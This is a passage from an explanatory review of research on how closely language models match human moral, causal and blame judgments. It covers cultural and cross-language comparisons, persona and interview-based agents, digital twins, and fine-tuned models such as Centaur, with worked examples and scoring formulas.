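Of the 19 models tested, only three scored below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest from people, mainly because it nearly always chose the same side of a contrast, which the score penalises heavily. The penalty is much smaller for choosing both sides about equally often. A program that flipped a coin would be off by only 0.245 on age, and by less on gender, fitness and status, where people's preferences are weaker, so it could plausibly rival the best models in the study.

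Jin and colleagues found no general disadvantage for languages with few speakers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on all nine Moral Machine factors and found that the distance between model and human judgments shrinks by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size. Versions that reason at length also came closer to people, especially among the smaller models. But the study compared models with a worldwide aggregate of human judgments, which a model can approach without learning how countries differ.

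### How a world average can look like cultural knowledge

The invented example below shows the percentage of choices that spare the young in four countries, for people and for three models prompted separately for each country.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Mean gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | | |
| World average | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 10 | 0 |
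| Too high everywhere | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 15 | 1 |
| Wrong order | 60 | 65 | 65 | 70 | 12.5 | −0.3 |

The model that ignores differences between countries and gives each one the world average has the smallest gap. Even the model that puts the countries in the wrong order has a smaller gap than the one that reproduces every difference between them exactly.

The slope in the last column exposes this. With h_c and m_c for the human and model shares in country c, and h̄ and m̄ for their means across countries, it is

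b = Σ(h_c − h̄)(m_c − m̄) / Σ(h_c − h̄)².

A slope of 1 means that when people in two countries differ by 10 points, the model's answers for those countries also differ by 10 points on average. If the slope is 0, the model's answers do not vary with the human differences. Researchers can also compare the model's answers for one country with the answers of people in another. If the score is hardly worse than it was for the first country, the model was not representing that country in particular.

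Real models often resemble the world-average row. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers with countries' scores on six cultural dimensions. The models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every dimension, and the study concluded that distance from the human scores was not a sufficient measure by itself.

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested whether models rank countries in the same order as people do, rather than whether they match the level of preference in each country. They asked whom a robot should help first instead of whom a car should spare, and gave four models nine such dilemmas in versions for the US, China, Japan and Mexico. For each pair of countries, they checked whether the one whose people had the stronger preference in the Moral Machine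 also had the stronger preference in the model's answers. Their score, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, including ties.

Over 864 pairs, τ was 0.086, so right orderings outnumbered wrong ones by only about 74. Mistral Large reached 0.315, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite were all between −0.06 and 0.07. Many pairs were ties because the models gave the same answer in every run. When the choice was between helping many and helping few, GPT-4o showed no net difference between countries in 40 of 48 results. If a model helps the larger group in all 100 runs for both countries, its answers cannot reflect that Americans favour the many more strongly than Japanese people do. Its probabilities might still differ slightly in the right direction, but 100 runs would be too few to detect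 this.

The human rankings came from judgments about fatal crashes, and people in the four countries might rank differently when asked whom a robot should help. The low τ may therefore not be entirely due to the models. The only prompts that consistently raised it included examples of each country's tendencies, which gave the models part of the answer.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result across 20 countries. The study gave models the Moral Machine dilemmas in each country's language. For one model, Phi-4, adding a description of the country's values to the prompt reduced the average distance only from 0.454 to 0.452. The paper's own method, which averages the model's scores over four survey-based personas per country and then pulls each answer towards the country's running average,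 reduced it to 0.346.

Much of this gain may not reflect cultural knowledge, because most of the smaller model's improvement remained when the researchers used another country's survey profile. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correct profiles reduced the distance by 0.07 to 0.09, depending on the baseline, and the distance was at most 0.003 greater with the wrong ones. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, it was about 0.02 greater with the wrong profiles than with the correct ones. Dao-Sy and colleagues note that less extreme answers score better on this distance measure, and averaging tends to produce such answers for any country.

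### Asking in a language and naming a country

A researcher who wants to know how people in Mexico would judge a dilemma can write it in Spanish without naming a country, or write it in English and set it in Mexico. The answers can differ because the model gives its own verdict in the first case, perhaps influenced by what Spanish-speaking authors have written. When the prompt names Mexico, the model is more likely to predict what Mexicans would say, and it may base that prediction on what English-speaking authors have written about them.

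Researchers do not agree on what a model should do when only the language changes. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) started from the hypothesis that models share the preferences of a language's speakers, but it also calls a model inconsistent if its preferences differ between languages. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), in which people and models stated the moral of a story, treats too little difference between languages as the problem. Nearly all the models gave morals that were more alike across languages than people's were. Either standard can be reasonable, depending on the user. Someone in Chicago who writes in Spanish has not asked for the Mexican view, but a company launching a product in Mexico may want it.

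A language is also a poor stand-in for a country. Jin and colleagues' country mapping lists Spanish as the only language of Spain, Mexico and Argentina, so a model gets the same vector for all three. Yet Awad and colleagues found Spain in the Western cluster and Latin America in the Southern one. Any difference between these countries' misalignment scores comes entirely from the human data.

Translation adds another uncertainty, because one mistranslated word, such as "elderly" or "homeless", can change the dilemma the model is given. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate and had online workers rate the results in 44 of the 107 languages. Most of those languages averaged at least 3 out of 5, where 3 meant that a substantial amount of the meaning survived. Polish and Amharic averaged below 2.5, but each had only one rater.

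A researcher can separate the effects of language and country by testing every combination of the two. The invented results below give the percentage of runs in which a model spares the larger group.

| | No country named | United States named | Japan named |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Japanese | 80 | 88 | 68 |

Switching from English to Japanese lowers the share by 10 points if the prompt names no country, but by only 2 if it names one. This model seems to use the language mainly as a clue to where the question comes from. If the drop had stayed at 10 points when the prompt named a country, the translation or the model's training in Japanese would be a more likely cause. Ng and Kasneci deliberately varied language and country together, as a deployed robot would encounter them, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two.

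### Cultural alignment under a change of format

Differences between countries are often small compared with the effects of answer format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across 15 countries' answers was 0.114, and the format changes often moved the models' answers by more than that. A model could therefore look closest to one country in one format and to a different country in another.

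They also had little success in prompting models to answer like people from a particular country. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Some of this distance may come from comparing a single reply with a country's average, which can be far from any individual's answer when opinion is divided.

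The study also revisited a finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. The model ranked the countries when it had a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when the researchers added a neutral midpoint, it chose that in every comparison. The Moral Machine didn't offer people a neutral option either, so forcing models to choose at least makes their answers comparable with people's. But a forced choice can't show whether a model has a real preference or just breaks ties in one direction.

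However, Jin and colleagues found some stability when they reworded their introductory sentence five ways for two Llama models in 14 languages. At least four of the five versions produced the same answer for 75.9% of the dilemmas, though the test did not change the answer format. Khan and colleagues also say that alignment may be stable in narrower circumstances, and that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. A format effect also distorts comparisons between countries less than comparisons of levels. If reversing the options adds 10 points to a model's answers for every country, the slope stays the same. Repeating the slope calculation in several formats would show whether the effect is that uniform.

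### What remains untested for causation and blame

The model studies above cover whom to save, whom to help, the morals of stories, and general values and opinions, but not who caused an outcome or how much blame someone deserves. Good agreement on those subjects would not establish good agreement on cause or blame. Khan and colleagues found that, in both the human data and the models' answers, grouping countries by one or two cultural dimensions predicted their grouping on all six dimensions little better than chance.

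There is also less human evidence on causation than on blame. Barrett and colleagues measured moral judgments, and Zemba and colleagues measured responsibility in their experiment on the Japanese school principal. Neither study shows whether breaking an office policy makes Jane more of a cause of the computer crash to people in Japan than to people in the United States. The bilingual SAB-Bench can't show this either, because the same two psychologists labelled both languages.

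For blame, the stories about the poisoned water and the stolen bag would make a good test. For each society c and story s, let the excuse be

e_cs = (badness of the deliberate act) − (badness of the same act done by mistake).

A researcher could prompt a model to predict both ratings for each society and compare its values of e_cs with people's. Suppose a mistake lowers the rating by 4 points in Los Angeles and by 1 point on Yasawa. A model that predicts a reduction of 2.5 points in both places gets the average right but misses the cultural difference. The researcher would also have to compare the values story by story, as the Malagasy example shows. Prompting in the local language would often be impractical, since even the 107 languages that Jin and colleagues used do not include Fijian.

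## Individual differences: personas and agents built from interviews

People in the same country can also disagree about whether Jane caused the computer crash. Researchers try to capture such differences with personas, or with agents that use a long record of what one real person has said to imitate that person. Whether either method works depends on what the model is supposed to reproduce.

| Target | What to compare |
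|---|---|
| The average person | The mean rating or majority answer for each story |
| The spread across people | The share of people who give each answer |
| Differences between groups | The gap between, say, older and younger people on the same story |
| One person's pattern | Which answers the same person gives to different questions |

A model can succeed on one target and fail on another. In the invented example below, six people say whether Jane caused the crash and whether she deserves blame, and a model simulates each of them.

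| Respondent | Person: cause | Person: blame | Model: cause | Model: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | No | Yes |

Four of the six people call Jane a cause of the crash and three blame her, and the model's simulated people give the same totals. But all three real people who blame Jane also think she caused the crash, while two of the three simulated people who blame her say she did not. The correlation between calling Jane a cause and blaming her is 0.71 for the real people and −0.71 for the simulated ones. A psychologist who used the simulation to study whether people blame those they regard as causes would reach the opposite conclusion from one who asked the real people.

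Scores that compare shares one story at a time, as in MoCa and the Reddit study by Russo and colleagues, cannot detect this error. Wu and Dreher similarly distinguish three problems: forecasting an average effect, reproducing an individual, and reproducing the relationships among judgments.

### Agents built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to simulate particular individuals. An AI interviewer interviewed 1,052 US adults for two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. To simulate each person, the researchers put the whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

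The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They filled in a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The repeat shows how consistent people are. On average, participants gave the same survey answer both times on 81.25% of questions, and the agents matched their original answers on 68.85%. The normalised accuracy is the agent's match rate divided by the person's own:

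68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85.

The agents got 69% of the answers right. The 85% figure is normalised accuracy, which divides the share of answers an agent matches by the share the person repeats, to allow for people who are inconsistent. If one person repeats 90% of her answers and her agent matches 72%, the normalised accuracy is 0.80. If another repeats only 60% and his agent matches 54%, it is 0.90, although his agent got fewer answers right.

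Random guessing would match 27% of the answers, a normalised accuracy of 0.33, compared with 0.85 for the agents built from interviews. Agents that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, which is about 58% of the answers. The interview therefore added about 11 percentage points, or 20 of the 177 questions, which is roughly half the gap between the demographic agents and people's own consistency.

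Normalised accuracy can exceed 1. Suppose a person would answer yes to a question on 80% of occasions. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but an agent that always says yes matches her 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or 1.18. An agent that scores 0.85 may therefore be able to improve by more than 0.15.

The content of the interviews seems to matter more than the participants' way of speaking. Agents given a bullet-point summary still scored 0.83, and agents given a random fifth of the transcript scored 0.79. Agents given a short self-description by the participant scored 0.70, no better than agents given demographics. Interviews also reduced the difference in accuracy between political groups, from 12.4 percentage points with demographics to 7.9.

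The interviews did not help significantly in the money games, which measured generosity, trust and cooperation. The agents' average error was about the same with the interview as with only demographics. A 2026 revision of the paper uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, and the simulated players still behaved too rationally, even with richer information about each person.

### The experiment on intention and harm

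One of the five experiments, originally by Ames and Fiske, concerns blame. Participants read about a nursing home employee who switched patients' medications, either intentionally or unintentionally. They then chose from a set of tasks, such as giving an opinion on how to blame and punish the employee or taking a quiz about healthcare costs. Both people and agents were more likely to choose the tasks about blame and punishment if they had read the intentional version.

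The participants and the interview agents reproduced the original findings in the same four of the five experiments. The table gives the effect sizes (Cohen's d).

| Experiment | People | Interview agents | Demographic agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention and harm | 9.45 | 12.59 | 13.43 |
| Fairness and feeling upset | 0.40 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| Stepping into a conflict | 0.90 | 2.98 | 4.22 |
| Dehumanisation and harm | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
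| Power and trust | 0.33 | 2.97 | 5.52 |

The effect sizes for people and interview agents had a correlation of 0.98, but this depends heavily on the first row. Without it, the correlation across the remaining four experiments is 0.75. In those four, the three effects that people showed were three to nine times as large among the agents. The first row's d of 9.45 is puzzling because it would mean that the two groups of people barely overlapped. The researchers may have calculated it on a different scale from the rest.

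The demographic agents also reproduced the effect of intention, so this result does not depend on knowing much about each person. The effect is an average difference between two versions of a story, so an agent could show it and still blame the employee when the person it imitates would not.

### Digital twins on new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested individual prediction on a wider range of questions. A digital twin is a model that has detailed information about one person and answers on that person's behalf. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The researchers then gave the same people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article.

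Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answers and their twin's, where each gap is divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The correlation measures whether people with higher ratings on an outcome also have twins with higher ratings. The table compares the full twins with simpler methods.

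| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The difference in accuracy between twins given hundreds of answers and twins given demographics was within chance. The answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variance between people. People's inconsistency also limits how high the correlation can go. If their answers on two occasions had a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect prediction of each person's stable opinion would correlate with their answers at only √0.5, or about 0.71, though this is still far above the twins' 0.20.

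As with ratings of moral acts, the correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people rate themselves 2 and 4, their demographic personas answer 3 and 3, and their full twins answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by one point per person, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, partly because they calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose everyone rates lying at about 2 and rescuing a stranger at about 6. A model that predicts those two ratings for every person will rank the acts correctly each time, but its predictions won't show who condemns lying more than others do. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, which tests whether the model predicts how people differ.

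The two studies also used different information and different questions. Life-history interviews may reveal attitudes that a personality questionnaire misses, and they may be more useful for predicting social attitudes than reactions to an unfamiliar product. Peng and colleagues worried that some interview questions might resemble the survey questions used to test the agents. For the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions with duplicate or nearly duplicate wording.

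The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of the same model with no personal information (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people the twins represented (0.252). Changing the temperature or the underlying model helped little, and the best version reached a correlation of 0.23.

The results by topic give mixed evidence on how well the twins would predict moral judgments. Correlations were higher for outcomes about conflict and helping others, but lower where one answer was more socially acceptable. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. A study of blame that relied on twins could therefore represent some participants better than others.

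### Personas that misportray and flatten groups

Most simulated participants are built from far less information than these agents, often just a label such as "woman" or "person with impaired vision". Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested such labels with 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models from 2023. The identities covered race, gender, age, disability and combinations of race and gender.

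Some participants answered as members of their own group, while people outside the group wrote what they imagined a member would say. The researchers compared 100 model responses per identity with both sets of human responses. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checked whether the nearest human response came from a member or an imitator. They also used five other measures to compare the wording, the average meaning and the answers on a five-point scale. They defined misportrayal as model responses being closer to the imitations than to the members' responses.

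One question asked what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Across four models and six measures, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it discussed not being able to see images of crowds at the border.

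Flattening means that a model's responses vary less than those of real group members. The researchers measured this by the variety of words, the distance between the responses' meanings and the number of different answers on the five-point scale. For nearly every model and identity, the responses varied less than people's did, and the GPT models typically used only three of the five points in 100 responses. People rated their own responses on that scale, whereas GPT-3.5 classified the models' responses. This may account for some of the difference on the scale, but it does not affect the two measures based on the text.

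At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense, and its responses were still less varied in meaning than people's. Using names such as Darnell Pierre instead of identity labels often brought the responses for Black men and women closer to those of real group members, but did not eliminate the difference.

Wang and colleagues argue that both problems come from training on online text. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so text that names a group may come from outsiders, and training rewards the most likely response rather than the full range of responses. But they found no misportrayal on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, where identity made little difference to the answers. A blame rating is closer to those tasks than to an essay about one's life, so these results do not show that personas would misportray groups when rating Jane.

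### How much demographics can predict

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) measured how well personal traits predict people's own answers, using a regression that separates the effect of these traits from that of the text. Two of the paper's datasets contain ratings of how socially acceptable an action is, one from mostly American crowdworkers and the other from volunteers in 87 countries.

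| Share of variance explained by | Crowdworkers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal traits | 9.7% | 0.5% |
| The text | 33.5% | 50.8% |
| Neither | 56.8% | 48.7% |

The last row includes personal history, unmeasured values, different readings of the text and random error. Once differences between texts are removed, traits account for about 15% of the remaining variance among the crowdworkers and 1% among the volunteers. Knowing a person's traits would reduce the typical error in predicting their rating of a given text by about 8% for crowdworkers and 0.5% for volunteers. By comparison, traits explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012, although those traits included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics.

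Persona prompts worked best on questions where the traits in the prompt helped predict people's answers. On questions from a US election survey, one of the best models recovered about 81% of the variance that a regression on the same traits could explain. When the traits explained less than 10% of the variance in answers, the model's predictions often explained almost none of it.

Ignoring a persona is an error only if the real groups differ. Suppose 62% of older people and 60% of younger people blame Jane. A model that gives 61% for both groups is off by one point for each. A model that gives 80% for older people and 42% for younger people responds to the persona, but it stereotypes the groups by turning a two-point difference into a 38-point one. A study would need more than 9,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point difference.

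The same caution applies to the weak effects of personas in the whistleblower and Reddit studies. MoCa's personas had larger effects, but without a sample of real anti-vaccine activists, we can't tell whether those changes were right. Weak responses to country prompts are easier to count as errors, because the Moral Machine provides evidence that countries differ.

The datasets that Hu and Collier analysed contain no causal judgments. Demographics might predict causal judgments even less well than they predict social acceptability, or they might predict them better for some stories. Only human data can show which is true.

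### Training on human choices

Another approach is to train the model on human answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, accepts that Centaur predicts some participants' decisions in the test data well, but argues that judging such a model requires closely examining its training data.

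Schröder and colleagues tested Centaur on moral stories outside that collection. They took the 30 scenarios on which GPT-4o-mini's ratings had correlated at 0.99 with people's average ratings, and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words or even one letter. In one, cutting off a village elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48 on a scale from −4 to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. In another, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners. People's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 3.86 to 3.81.

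| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur performed almost identically to Llama, the model it was built from, so training on millions of human choices brought no clear benefit here. Both did better than the two GPT models, but their ratings changed just over half as much as people's.

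The narrower range of human ratings explains some of the drop in correlation. The original scenarios were all clearly good or clearly bad, while people rated many of the reworded ones near neutral, so the standard deviation of their average ratings fell from about 2.9 points to 1.3. If Centaur's errors had stayed the same size, this alone would have lowered its correlation to about 0.95, but it fell to 0.61. Some rewordings are also bizarre, such as closing a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. The prisoner example is ordinary, though, and GPT-4o-mini missed the change in meaning there too. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may handle such details better.

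This experiment compared average ratings, so it did not test whether Centaur can distinguish between individuals. Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for their digital twins, and it performed worse than GPT-4.1. They caution that the reason could be the older Llama model Centaur is built on or their own formatting. Fine-tuning looked more useful in the kidney allocation study, but that study tested the models on the same kind of decisions they were trained on.

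### Testing one person's causal judgments

None of these studies tested whether an agent can predict how a particular person's causal judgments change between stories. To do that, a researcher could ask people how much Jane caused the crash when she breaks the office policy and when she follows it. For person i, the effect of the rule is

dᵢ = (rating when Jane breaks the rule) − (rating when she follows it).

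The score would be the correlation across people between dᵢ and the same difference in their agents' ratings. People would also have to repeat the task two weeks later to show how reliable dᵢ is, because a difference between two ratings contains the random error of both. If the correlation between dᵢ on the two occasions is ρ, agents that perfectly reproduced each person's stable tendency would reach a correlation of √ρ. With ρ = 0.36, this ceiling is 0.60, so a correlation of 0.30 would be half the ceiling.

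Using several plots for each person would raise the ceiling. If k plots measure the same tendency equally well, the reliability of a person's average difference is

kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

For ten plots and ρ = 0.36, this is 0.85, and the ceiling rises to 0.92. Each person would have to judge 20 stories on each occasion, whereas MoCa's participants judged five or six stories once.
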